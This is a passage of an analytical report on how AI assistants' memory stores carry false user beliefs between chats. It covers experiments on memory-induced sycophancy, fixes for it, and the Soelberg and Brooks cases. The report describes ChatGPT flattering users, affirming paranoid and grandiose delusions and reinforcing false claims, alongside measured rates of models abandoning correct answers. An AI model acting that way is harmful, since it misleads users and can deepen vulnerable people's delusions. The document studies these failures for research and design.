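A more general weakness is that all the conversations are artificial. The simulated users had instructions to state a misconception, stick to the subject and, in most conditions, persist when challenged. Real users mention a mistaken belief in passing, change the subject or stop replying. Their assistants also accumulate months of other memories, which might dilute a false one, or reinforce it if they are consistent with it. The researchers accept that their conversations are not fully representative of real ones. MIT News reports that a study of real users by researchers at MIT and Penn State University found that personalisation features often make models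 more agreeable over long conversations. This is consistent with the simulated results, but the study does not isolate the effect of extraction.

The moral questions raise a different doubt, because they concern moral norms rather than facts. In one, a bully demands everybody's lunch money, and Sam wants to keep his. The dataset counts standing up to the bully as the right answer and running out of the room as the wrong one. It labels as a misconception the view that it is safer to avoid confrontation and walk away, though many parents would give their children that advice. In other examples, the user thinks that strict boundaries are essential for teenagers, or that a nappy change can wait if the baby seems comfortable. An assistant that gives some weight to such views may simply be taking the user's values into account.

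The moral figures therefore come closer to measuring how easily a stored opinion can change a decision when the model has no firm answer of its own. They are a poor estimate of how often an assistant would repeat a false fact. The science questions are the relevant test for that, and the effect there was small.

This objection applies less to the comparisons between conditions. GPT-5.2 also saw the user's moral view when it read the chat history, but it then changed only 5.7% of its correct answers. Respect for the user's values cannot explain why the same view had about seven times as much influence after passing through Mem0.

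### Three remedies and their costs

The researchers tested three remedies, all on Mem0 with GPT-5.2. They also ran a recall test with 1,986 multiple-choice questions about ten long dialogues to see whether a remedy made the memory less useful. In the table below, lower is better for the first two columns of figures and higher is better for the last.

| Setup | Sycophancy, science | Sycophancy, moral | Correct answers, recall test |
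|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 unchanged | 4.3% | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warning added to the prompt | 2.4% | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Assistant's messages included | 2.2% | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| Prose summary instead of memories | 1.3% | 12.8% | 75.7% |

The first remedy is a warning that the memories may reflect opinions or misconceptions rather than verified facts. It is the easiest to add because it doesn't change the memory store. It was also the only remedy that lowered the recall score, which fell by one percentage point. The researchers suspect that a general warning makes the model rely less on useful memories as well as false ones.

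Kwon saw a stronger version of the same trade-off. In one test, a model approved or refused expenses using an outdated budget figure. A mild note that the figure had not been reconciled cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong decisions from 67% to 6%, but had no effect on GPT-4o-mini's. An explicit instruction not to trust the memory nearly eliminated wrong decisions on every model. But in the test about access rights, when Kwon gave the same instruction with a correct memory, the models referred every request to somebody else.

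The second remedy gets the assistant's words into the memory store by labelling all messages as the user's before Mem0 processes them. This cut moral sycophancy by half, but the resulting memories attribute the assistant's corrections to the user. In one example, the user had argued for ending a relationship by text message and the assistant had argued for doing it face to face. Mem0 recorded that the user believed both. In another, it recorded that the user "holds conflicting views" on a technical question, when the user held one view and the assistant the other. Writer says on its website that this method works cleanly with existing memory systems, but the researchers regard it as a probe, not something to deploy. They think it more promising to have extraction keep both positions and record who held which.

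The third remedy replaces extraction with a prose summary of the conversation. GPT-5.2 writes the summary, which is about a fifth of the conversation's length and identifies who said what. In the smoking example, the summary included both the user's view that smoking habits were consistent across the groups and the assistant's reply that they often differ, and the model kept its correct answer. Summaries had the best results on all three measures, although the rate on moral questions, 12.8%, was still about twice the rate with the chat history.

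Summaries may do worse over a long history. Each MIST user had a single short conversation, so there was only one summary and no earlier one for it to contradict. The researchers' version cannot reconcile a new summary with older ones. If a user moves house, changes jobs or gives up a mistaken belief, the old and new statements both remain, and the contradictions and the amount of text increase as the history grows. Zep makes this point strongly. It sells the alternative to summaries, but the researchers agree that their results do not justify replacing extraction with summaries in real products.

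The researchers trained small classifiers to predict, from the question and the memories, whether GPT-5.2 would abandon its correct answer. The classifiers did poorly in most cases, so the team did not pursue a filter to remove dangerous memories. This is not surprising if the missing correction is the problem, because the text of a memory does not show what extraction left out.

### Recording who said what

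Keeping both speakers in the memory store creates another risk, because an assistant's proposal can be recorded as if the user had agreed to it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined this risk in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*. For example, an assistant might propose to decline all future sales pitches, and the user might change the subject without agreeing. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should ask before declining it. In two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, between 86% and 100% of the ignored proposals that remained in memory were recorded as confirmed information or as facts about the user. Mem0's rule against using the assistant's messages may lose corrections, but it offers some protection against this mistake.

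Chen and colleagues also tested whether it helps to store the user's response. A model passed a case only if it acted on a proposal when the user had accepted it and asked first when the user had ignored it. With only the text of the proposals, DeepSeek-Flash passed 4% of cases. Adding a note on whether the user had accepted raised this to 43%, or 73% when the model reasoned before it answered. With the complete conversation history, from which the model could have worked out what the user had agreed to, it passed only 6% without reasoning and 16% with it.

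Some newer memory designs store this kind of information. *Eywa* (2026) aims to record corrections and rejections, instead of treating every memory as a plain statement that is always true, and to make each memory traceable to its evidence. *HabitusMem* (2026) stores each claim with the evidence for it, the situations it applies to and its current status. It distinguishes a correction, which changes the assistant's record of what happened, from a new preference and from a request to stop using information that may still be true.

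For the user with the dietary studies, such an entry could record that they consider smoking habits similar across dietary groups, that the assistant disputed this, and that the user did not change their mind. It would be one sentence longer than Mem0's version. The model would still have to use the added sentence well, and *HabitusMem* notes the same caveat about its own records.

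## False claims that a rule or fact has recently changed

In an invented example, a freelance translator has to file his tax return by 31 January each year. In October he sees a headline about another country's tax office and thinks it is about his own. While an assistant is helping him with an invoice, he tells it that the tax deadline has moved to 28 February, and the product saves this to memory. In January he starts a new conversation and asks for a week-by-week plan for finishing his return. If the plan runs to the end of February, he will file four weeks late.

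### What the model can judge without looking anything up

As with the invented ban on balcony barbecues, the model has probably learned the old rule, but that is only weak evidence that the rule hasn't changed since the model's training cutoff. *AntiLeakBench* (2024), a method for building tests from facts that changed after a model's cutoff, uses the footballer Lionel Messi's move from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami as an example. If a model was trained before the move, its training data would support the news about Miami no better than an invented transfer to another club.

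Common sense was enough to classify some of the fact-checked news items in *Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback* (2024), even though all of them were later than the models' cutoffs. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) describes a check in which GPT-4o-mini judged 800 false claims about eight events that it appeared not to know. The model also had to classify the basis for each verdict as specific facts from training, general knowledge, resemblance to a known conspiracy theory, or no reliable basis. General knowledge is enough to reject a claim that the World Economic Forum implants microchips, but it can't settle the translator's claim. Tax offices do sometimes move deadlines, and the end of February is a believable date, so a model without web search has no reliable basis for a verdict either way.

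It is reasonable for the assistant to defer to the user to some extent. He lives in the country and files there every year, and people who mention a new deadline have often had a letter about it. An assistant that rejected every report of a change would miss real changes made after its training cutoff. But he is a less reliable source on tax law than on his own address. In October, the assistant could sensibly say that it knows of a 31 January deadline and cannot confirm a change, and suggest that he check with the tax office. Its answer in January will depend on how much of that doubt the saved memory includes.

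### Three ways to store the remark

| Saved memory | Still true if the deadline never moved? | What it supports in January |
|---|---|---|
| "On 12 October 2026 the user said that the tax deadline had moved from 31 January to 28 February. Nobody has checked this." | Yes | Looking up the date before making a plan |
| "The user believes that the tax deadline is 28 February." | Yes, unless he has since found out | Telling him that the usual date is 31 January and asking where he saw the new one |
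| "The tax deadline is 28 February." | No | A plan that runs to the end of February |

The dated report is the most useful of these. It includes the old date, which the model can compare with its own knowledge, and it shows roughly when to look for an announcement. The entry about his belief is accurate but vague. If the tax office did announce a change in November, the entry would not show whether he formed his belief before or after. It could also lead to memory-induced sycophancy, since a model may plan around February simply because he expects it. The bare statement doesn't show whether it came from him or from the tax office's website. It also has no year, so it could mislead him again the following January.

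Kwon compared similar wordings in the scenario about Alice's administrator rights, with a false memory placed directly in the prompt. When the memory stated flatly that she was an administrator, all five models granted 81% of the requests (the mix of requests in the test determined this figure). Attributing the statement to a user changed almost nothing on four models and lowered the rate to 47% on Claude Haiku. Hedging with "a user thinks" lowered the rate to zero on every model, and "recorded but never verified" lowered it to 1% or less. With "reportedly", the rate was the same as for the flat statement on four of the five models.

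So naming the speaker seems to do little unless the sentence is also tentative. An entry reading "The user said that the deadline had moved" might have much the same effect as the bare statement, and the dated report's protection would come mainly from "Nobody has checked this." The entry about his belief may work better than its vagueness suggests. However, the models in Kwon's test could refer a doubtful request to somebody else, an obvious way to be careful. A model asked for a weekly plan has no such option and may be less cautious.

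Kwon also instructed the extraction model to keep any hedges in the original remark. Wrong decisions fell from 45% to 10%, and memories of confident statements stayed confident. This wouldn't help with the translator's remark, because he said without hedging that the deadline had moved. The extraction step would have to add its own warning because the claim is about a public rule.

In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a claim's source disappears from memory altogether. They wrote pairs of conversations in which the same claim came either from the user or from a source without the user's authority, such as a third party's report. They then gave seven models a task that depended on the claim. With only a bare statement in memory, the models acted on 50.3% of the unauthorised claims and 49.4% of the authorised ones, so they did not distinguish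 between the two. Mentioning the source in the sentence lowered the rate for unauthorised claims to 40.5%. Adding an explicit label for the claim's authority lowered it to 2.7%, and the models completed as many legitimate tasks as before.

These labels would not have helped the translator, because the benchmark treats whatever a user says directly as authorised. It tests permission to act, and Zhan and colleagues say that their labels do not rank claims by truth. Their definition of authority does allow a finer distinction, because it depends on what the information is used for. In their example, a calendar can confirm that a time slot is free but not that the user wants to book it. Similarly, the translator has full authority over which clients to invoice but no authority over when his tax return is due.

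The dated report is also the longest version, and memory systems tend to shorten what they store. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, wrote 60 claims in two forms. One gave the source and degree of certainty in labelled fields, and the other gave them in brackets after the claim. A model then had to compress eight notes into 25 words. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the labelled notes kept their qualification 44% of the time and became plain facts 11% of the time, compared with 21% and 28% for the bracketed notes. The model left out the remaining claims. Making the bracketed text longer did not help. The test covered two Claude models and very tight limits, so the exact figures may not apply to consumer products, but the labels are easy to add.

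### How much one remark should count

A simple calculation shows how strongly the translator's remark should affect the assistant's view. The numbers are only illustrative. Suppose the chance that the deadline has moved this year is 5% before he says anything, and that he is ten times as likely to say it has moved if this is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds by ten:

odds = (0.05 / 0.95) × 10 ≈ 0.53

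probability = 0.53 / (1 + 0.53) ≈ 34%

His remark raises the probability about sevenfold, to 34%. He is still more likely wrong than right, so it is sensible to check. The calculation shows how a careful reader of the notes would reason and does not describe what a language model computes.

Now suppose the memory store contains the claim three times by January. One copy is the original saved memory. Another is in a summary of the October conversation, and the last comes from a later chat in which the assistant itself suggested finishing the return in February. If a reader treats these as three independent witnesses, the odds go up by ten each time:

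odds = (0.05 / 0.95) × 10 × 10 × 10 ≈ 52.6

probability = 52.6 / (1 + 52.6) ≈ 98%

The summary and the later entry are copies of the translator's remark, so it is a mistake to count them as new evidence. Once he had made the remark, the product would have written both whether or not he was right, so each multiplies the odds by one and the probability should stay at 34%. A letter from his accountant would be new evidence, unless the accountant had only heard the news from him.

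To avoid double counting, the January model must be able to trace the three entries to one conversation. A record like Ohrimenko's graph of which messages contributed to which replies would show this. Without such a record, the entries' agreement would make them seem more reliable, as agreement between notes normally does.

### Forgotten evidence

People also forget why they believe things. Most adults know the boiling point of water but could not say who told them. In *Change in View* (1986), the philosopher Gilbert Harman discussed whether people may keep such beliefs. He rejected the rule that people should give up any belief for which they no longer have an adequate justification in mind, because they rarely keep track of their reasons and would have to give up almost everything they believe. He accepted a weaker rule, that people may keep a belief only until they come to think their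 reasons for it were bad.

In "Internalism Exposed" (1999), Alvin Goldman describes Sally, who once read about the health benefits of broccoli in the science section of a respected newspaper. She still believes what she read but has forgotten where she read it. Goldman thinks her belief is justified. He thinks it would not be justified if she had read the same thing in an unreliable tabloid, even though everything she can now recall is the same in both cases. He concludes that justification can depend on a belief's history, including parts the believer has forgotten. He is arguing against internalism, the view that justification depends only on what is accessible to the believer now.

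These positions lead to different conclusions about the bare entry in the translator's memory store. Under Harman's rule, a model may go on relying on "The tax deadline is 28 February" if it has no particular reason to distrust it. The model's knowledge of the old deadline may be such a reason, but a weak one, because a real change would also have replaced an older deadline. By Goldman's standard, the entry is no better than a misread headline, and three months in storage have not improved it. Goldman had earlier described memory as only conditionally reliable, because it can be expected to deliver true beliefs only if true beliefs went in, and the same applies to a memory store.

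The comparison works well for a bare entry because the model, like Sally, has a claim but no access to the grounds for it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing evidence in AI agents, likewise notes that if a system stores a memory without its source, a later check can examine only the content. But Sally read the article and presumably found it credible before she believed it, whereas a product can save the translator's remark without anyone assessing it. Harman's permission to keep an old belief makes most sense for beliefs that somebody originally had reason to accept. The January model also has less reason to trust the entry than a person has to trust their own memory, because it did not forget the grounds itself but is reading a note about an earlier conversation, much as a new employee might find an unsigned note in a client's file.

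The practical case for not recording justifications is also weaker for software. Harman thought it reasonable not to keep track of every justification, partly because human memory is limited, but a product can store a date and a source in a few words, and it often still has the original conversation. Even Harman's lenient rule can require such a record. If the translator says in November that he misread the headline, the software should remove everything based on the headline, including the entry about finishing his return in February. It can find that entry only if something links it to the October remark.

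### Tests with outdated and contradictory memories

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests the opposite problem, in which a real change makes an old memory wrong. In each of its 400 scenarios, a user's later remark implies that an earlier one no longer holds. In one, a user says that they cycle to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg but not cycling, so the model has to make the connection. Each scenario has three questions, and the table shows the share that the best model and GPT-5.4 answered correctly. The first figure in each cell is for new information about the same fact, such as a new home address, and the second is for knock-on effects like the broken leg.

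| Type of question | Example | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Does the user still commute by bike? | 92% / 69% | 35% / 9% |
| Assumes the old situation | Since the user cycles daily, what maintenance does the bike need? | 30% / 14% | 2% / 2% |
| Neutral | Can you suggest a commute plan for this week? | 71% / 55% | 29% / 17% |

The results for questions with a false assumption are the most relevant to the translator. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually recognised an outdated fact when asked about it directly, but usually went along with it when the question took it for granted. The translator makes this kind of request if he asks for a plan "now that the deadline is in February". His case is harder in one respect, because in STALE the conversation history contains the information that refutes the assumption, whereas the correct tax deadline may be missing from the model's input.

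Assistants often answered wrongly even when the right information was in their input. Chao and colleagues found that LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems they tested, retrieved the newer evidence for 77.5% of the questions with a false assumption. In those cases the answer was still wrong 99% of the time. *MemSyco-Bench*, however, reports in its own analysis of STALE that errors were concentrated where retrieval had failed to supply the evidence. Whether errors come mainly from failing to retrieve the evidence or from failing to use it probably depends on the memory system.

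Doing well on STALE would not necessarily protect against a false report of change, and might even make things worse, because the newer remark is always right in its scenarios. Chao and colleagues also built a prototype, CUPMem, that reviews old memories whenever new information arrives and can mark them as outdated. It raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%. If the translator's memory store contained a correct entry from the previous year saying that he files by 31 January, a system that gives priority to new information could mark that entry as outdated because of his October remark. CUPMem can also mark a question as unresolved, which would suit this case better, but the benchmark does not test whether it would do so for a false claim.

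A test of contradictions in *Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. The researchers generated 100 long conversations between a user and an assistant and asked 20 questions about each, two per memory ability. One ability was noticing and reconciling contradictory statements far apart in the conversation. Another was using the latest version of a fact that the user had updated. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 1 against a list of criteria.

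The average score for contradictions never exceeded 0.053 across four models, several conversation lengths and three ways of supplying the history, the lowest of the ten abilities tested. Scores for updated facts ranged from 0.05 to 0.45. The models are from 2024 and 2025, and scores this close to zero may partly reflect strict criteria, so the figures are a poor guide to how often a current assistant would miss a contradiction. The gap between the two abilities is more informative because it shows that these models were better at adopting a new version of a fact than at pointing out that two statements conflict. Both tendencies make a model more likely to accept a false claim that something has changed.

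None of these studies puts a false report of a recent rule change into a memory store and then asks about the rule. In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could invent changes to real deadlines, fees and limits, store each one as a dated report, as a belief and as a bare statement, and compare the answers with those from an empty memory store. They would also need to include some real changes from after the training cutoff, because otherwise a model that ignored every report of change would get a perfect score. Until someone publishes such results, researchers can only infer the size of the problem from tests on related questions.

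### When a web search would catch the error

An assistant with web search can look up the deadline on the tax office's website, but first it has to see a reason to check. The translator's January question makes this less likely, because he asks for a plan rather than the due date. If the model's input contains "The tax deadline is 28 February", no information seems to be missing. An entry that includes "Nobody has checked this" gives the assistant a reason to search, as does a direct question about this year's deadline. The best time to search may be October, when the translator makes the claim, because the product could then store the result with his remark.

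The wording of the search also matters. A search for "tax return deadline" would probably find the official page. A search that repeated the stored claim, such as "tax deadline moved to 28 February", might bring up the foreign news story that misled the translator.

The model then has to choose the official page over the note, and the evidence on whether models do this is mixed. In Kwon's access test, three models received an authoritative directory showing Alice's real rights alongside the false memory, and all three made the correct decision every time. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, got much worse results with small Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In one scenario, an authoritative calendar entry put a meeting in Room B and an outdated note put it in Room A. The largest model ignored the note when it was plain, but followed it every time when the note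 had a later date than the calendar entry and other cues made it look more credible.

Averaged over the other conditions, dating the note later made the largest model 56 percentage points more likely to follow it, and a one-day difference was enough. An official-sounding source added only 14 points. Showing the date and source of both items raised the model's accuracy from 41% to 95%. Hu and Ramachandran tested much smaller models than those behind the main assistants. Like Kwon, they put the correct value into the prompt as text, so neither study measured how often an assistant would run a search.

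The result about dates is still worrying for claims of recent change. The later date on the note in the experiment was false, but the translator's remark really would be newer than the official page. He made it in October, and the page may date from April, because a tax office has no reason to announce that a deadline is unchanged. An assistant that always trusted the newest information would therefore choose the wrong deadline. It has to look for the page that applies to this tax year and treat the lack of any announcement as evidence against his claim.

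Even a successful search can fail to undo double counting. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the official page has a 98% chance of showing 31 January if the deadline has not moved, and a 2% chance if it has, because the page might be out of date. Finding 31 January there divides the odds that the deadline has moved by 49. An assistant that had given the translator's remark its proper weight would lower its probability of a move from 34% to about 1%. If it had counted the remark three times, it would go from 98% to about 52%, and would still consider February slightly more likely after reading the correct date.

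## False beliefs carried between chats in ordinary use

Other users have sincerely told ChatGPT false things with far more at stake than the translator, whose mistake about the tax deadline risked only a late return. Some of them, or their families, blame ChatGPT's memory for part of the harm. One such user was Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker in Greenwich, Connecticut. In 2025 he told ChatGPT that people were watching him and plotting against him. He came to suspect his mother, Suzanne Adams, and in August he killed her and himself.

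The Wall Street Journal's *A Troubled Man, His Chatbot and a Murder-Suicide in Old Greenwich* (2025) draws on nearly 23 hours of videos that Soelberg had posted online of his chats, though the reporters did not have his complete chat log. ChatGPT mostly agreed with him and sometimes added new suspicions, so some of the false claims in these chats came from the assistant. When he described his mother's anger about a printer he had switched off, it replied that her reaction fitted someone "protecting a surveillance asset". It also gave him a "clinical cognitive profile" that rated his risk of delusion as near zero.

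### What the Soelberg chats show about memory

The Wall Street Journal reported that Soelberg "appeared" to have used ChatGPT's memory, which kept the assistant in the same delusional story throughout his chats. One of his screenshots seems to show his saved memories. The part the newspaper describes is about "Bobby Zenith", the character he had given the chatbot, a friendly man in a backward baseball cap whose eyes "hint at hidden knowledge". It contains no claim about his mother or surveillance, so it is evidence of a stored persona rather than a stored false belief. But it may have led ChatGPT to play Bobby, the friend who believed him, again in each new chat.

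The reporters could not tell whether Soelberg had also let ChatGPT draw on his chat history, a setting that could have mattered more. In the accounts that Rehberger examined in spring 2025, the history supplied to new chats left out ChatGPT's replies. If Soelberg's worked the same way, each new chat would have begun with his accusations but without ChatGPT's agreement or its suggestion that he contact the emergency services, which it made after he claimed that someone had poisoned him.

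OpenAI said it was deeply saddened and had contacted the Greenwich police. It also said ChatGPT had encouraged Soelberg to seek help from outside professionals. After the newspaper's enquiry, OpenAI announced a planned update to help keep people in mental distress grounded in reality. The article quotes nothing from OpenAI about memory.

### Two lawsuits over the deaths

First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI and Microsoft in a California state court on 11 December 2025. The estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified her son's "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025). OpenAI called the situation "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it would review the filings, as quoted in LifeSiteNews' *ChatGPT blamed in lawsuit after son killed his mother, himself*.

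Soelberg's own estate sued OpenAI in federal court on 29 December. The suit explicitly alleges that ChatGPT used memory to accumulate Soelberg's thoughts and build on them, and that this, combined with its constant agreement, deepened his psychosis. This is one party's account, summarised by the estate's lawyers in Hagens Berman's *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Connecticut*. The summary also lists six specific design defects, such as accepting false premises and failing to recognise signs of psychosis, but memory is not one of them.

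Legal Newsline's *Murderer’s estate blames talks with ChatGPT for his crime* reports that the lawyers were still seeking transcripts from the days before the deaths. Complete transcripts could provide much better evidence about memory, because they could show whether ChatGPT brought up the alleged plot in a new chat before Soelberg mentioned it. If it did, the information must have come from outside that chat.

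No ruling known up to April 2026 from either court had decided memory's role. In February, a judge in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) grouped the Adams suit with eleven others against OpenAI and paused them all until a trial judge was assigned. OpenAI had supported the grouping and First County Bank had opposed it. Lawyers for other plaintiffs in the group allege that ChatGPT's "persistent memory that stockpiled intimate personal details" fostered dependency. This allegation concerns intimacy and would apply even if every stored detail were true.

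On 13 April, federal judge Richard Seeborg allowed the Soelberg estate's suit to continue alongside the state case, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. OpenAI had argued that the family was improperly using two courts over the same events. Seeborg found the allegations in the two cases different enough for both to proceed, and did not decide whether they were true.

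### Allan Brooks's mathematical discovery

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter near Toronto, spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT about a mathematical theory. He came to believe that the theory could break encryption and power a levitation machine. He asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether the discovery was real, and each time it reassured him. Brooks later gave his entire chat history to The New York Times, whose report appears in DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*.

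Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, thought memory between chats might be making such episodes worse. Chatbots tend to continue whatever story a conversation has established, and with memory on, she said, a fresh chat is "actually not fresh". She did not point to a place in the transcript where memory had this effect. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is most helpful with memory enabled and that users can turn it off.

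The dates suggest that memory of past chats did not start the delusion. OpenAI released the feature in April, not in February as the article says, and at first only to paying subscribers. Brooks began on the free version and subscribed during the first week. Within eight hours of his first question, about pi, ChatGPT had called one of his ideas "revolutionary" and told him that he was "not even remotely crazy". He probably didn't have the feature yet, although free users did have the older saved memories.

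Brooks later sued OpenAI, and his case is one of the twelve in the California group. His amended complaint (Tech Justice Law Project, 2025) alleges that ChatGPT "remembered and used" his interests in mathematics and physics to manipulate him, though that wording could also describe a single long chat.

Brooks began to recover when he described the theory to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true close to zero. The reporters gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 excerpts from his conversation with ChatGPT, fewer than 20 messages at a time, and asked for the next reply. Both models encouraged the fantasy much as ChatGPT had. The preceding messages therefore seem to have mattered more than the choice of model, and they had this effect without any memory store.

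In the same test, Brooks got a sensible answer from an assistant that had not helped build the theory. If ChatGPT's memory adds notes about the user's supposed discovery to a new conversation, starting again may not give the same protection. To check this, the reporters would have had to give a model only the saved memories and ask whether the theory was sound.

### Other explanations for the harm

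The length of Brooks's conversation is enough to explain much of what happened to him. Toner said that chatbots become more likely to go wrong as a conversation gets longer, and OpenAI's safeguards did not interrupt this one. We can't tell as easily how far this explanation applies to Soelberg, because the public videos show only selected parts of his chats.

ChatGPT was also unusually agreeable at the time. In late April 2025, about two weeks after the memory extension, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model, then withdrew it within days because it flattered users too much. Brooks's conversation about pi began on 6 May, after the withdrawal, and Soelberg's chats became increasingly delusional the same month. The withdrawn update therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the replies to both men show that ChatGPT still agreed very readily.

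These two changes came so close together that other users' accounts are hard to interpret. Dupré, in *Was This the Moment That AI Psychosis Began?*, describes two men whose wives became absorbed in a spiritual world that ChatGPT had helped create. When the men compared notes, they found that both marriages had begun to break down after the memory extension. The flattering model would explain the timing nearly as well. Dupré also notes that people have had similar crises with other chatbots, and that most of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users did not have one.

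Dupré's article shows memory at work most clearly in a less serious case. Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer, mentioned his divorce to ChatGPT while planning a summer trip. For months afterwards, it kept bringing up the divorce in unrelated conversations, although he objected. The divorce was real, but a false statement could presumably return in the same way.

Illness is a strong alternative explanation in Soelberg's case. Police reports dating back to 2018 describe alcoholism and suicide attempts. In December 2024, four months before the memory extension, he tried to convince an old friend that he had a "connection to the divine". Brooks had no history of mental illness. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of his chat saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use was significant, but Brooks's therapist did not consider him psychotic. Brooks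 denies that cannabis played a part.

Illness may lead someone to make a false claim, and memory may help explain why the assistant keeps accepting it. But a person with a fixed belief is likely to repeat it in every chat, so the assistant could continue the story without stored notes. Memory should matter most when the user has begun to doubt the belief, or asks about something else, and the assistant brings it up again. Neither newspaper describes such a case.

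### Tests with real users' histories

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) compared the same model's answers to the same questions with and without information about the user, using the chats of 38 students from 11 US colleges. This is the MIT and Penn State study that MIT News reported on. For two weeks, the students used a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini for whatever they would normally ask. They sent 90 queries each on average, and each student's queries formed one continuous conversation.

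Five models then answered ten requests for personal advice, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Each request ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" An answer counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o classified the answers, and it agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of a sample of 300.

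The models answered with no context, with a student's conversation, or with a memory profile condensed from that conversation. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with the conversation | Change with the memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
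| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the five models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the whole conversation it came from. The researchers controlled the input, so a user's illness or a change of model can't explain the difference. This is good evidence that adding a memory profile as they did makes some models more agreeable.

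This result is weaker evidence about the stored information itself, because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer. Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information a model has about the user. Two of their other results fit this. The accuracy of a model's picture of a student's personality made no significant difference to its advice, and unrelated, computer-generated conversations also made some models more agreeable, by 9 points for Gemini and 15 for Llama. Testing the instruction without a profile would have helped to separate the instruction's effect from the profile's.

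The content of the conversation mattered more in a test on politics. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each explained a possible government policy on topics such as immigration and taxes, and the students rated, on a four-point scale, how closely the explanations matched their own views. Including a student's conversation in the input did not by itself change the ratings significantly. But ratings were about a quarter to half a point higher when the model made a very accurate inference about the student's politics than when it made none. This test did not include memory profiles.

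None of these tasks involved a false factual claim in memory, and the researchers could not test the memory systems of commercial products. Their GPT-5.1 result, included in the April 2026 CHI conference version, suggests that newer models may respond differently. But Writer still found large effects on GPT-5.2's moral answers in a 2026 experiment with simulated chats.

### Tests with debates and long texts

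In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how a model's stated views change as text builds up in its input. The experiment had no human users. Each model answered a question, carried out a task and then answered the question again. In the debate task, two models argued over a moral dilemma or a potentially unsafe request. In the persuasion task, one model tried to change the other's mind over ten rounds. In the remaining tasks, a model read up to 80,000 words by or about a political or historical figure, or researched the subject on the web, and then answered survey questions on political issues.

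The table shows how often the models changed their stated position. The figures for persuasion are for factual arguments.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Web research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4 | Not tested | Not tested | 27.2% | 10.8% |
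| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not tested | Not tested | 13.0% | 9.5% |

The debates resemble Brooks's conversation more closely than the other tasks do, because in both the model receives sustained arguments for a position. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 changed their stated views mostly in the early rounds of persuasion. Their actions in related tasks changed more as the conversation went on.

A changed answer may be no worse than the original, since a model may have been given a good argument about a hard moral question. The comparison also lacks a control like Jain and colleagues' unrelated conversations, so some answers might have changed after any long text. And the models gave their second answers immediately, with the debate or book still in their input, whereas a memory store would have kept only a small part of it.

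One smaller test suggests that a small part of a text can be enough to change a model's answers. On ten survey questions, Grok 4 changed its position 90% of the time after reading the full text of three conservative works, and 77% of the time after reading only the ten most relevant sentences from each. DeepSeek V3.1 changed its answers too rarely for a useful comparison. Geng and colleagues attribute the shifts mainly to the overall framing of the texts, because hiding the most relevant sentences did not consistently reduce the shifts. Their results are evidence that text in a model's input can cause such shifts, but they apply to memory only to the extent that a product puts similarly influential text in that input.

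Neither study measured changes in users' beliefs or mental health. OpenAI's records might help, because paying subscribers got memory of past chats almost two months before free users did. If both groups were using the same model, OpenAI could check whether delusional themes started recurring more often in new chats after April among subscribers, but only after June among free users. Subscribers probably use ChatGPT more, so the useful comparison would be the change within each group.

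## Finding, correcting and deleting a false memory

In October, the freelance translator told his assistant that the deadline for his tax return had moved to 28 February. Suppose he learns from a tax office letter on 5 January that the return is still due on 31 January, and he wants the assistant to stop using the wrong date. If he uses ChatGPT, the false claim may be in a saved memory, the October chat, a later chat where ChatGPT suggested finishing the return in February, and the memory summary that ChatGPT generates in the background.

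### What he can change in ChatGPT

The memory summary is the easiest place to start. He can type a correction into a text field, or highlight the sentence about February and correct it there. If the summary doesn't mention the deadline, he can ask ChatGPT what it remembers about him.

He may also see an option called "Don't mention this again", which OpenAI says reduces future references to the information but does not delete its source. This option suits information that is true but unwelcome, such as the divorce that ChatGPT kept mentioning to Brian Del Rosario, but a false date needs to be corrected.

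Each copy of the claim has its own controls, and removing one copy can leave others behind.

| Where the claim is | What he can do | What remains |
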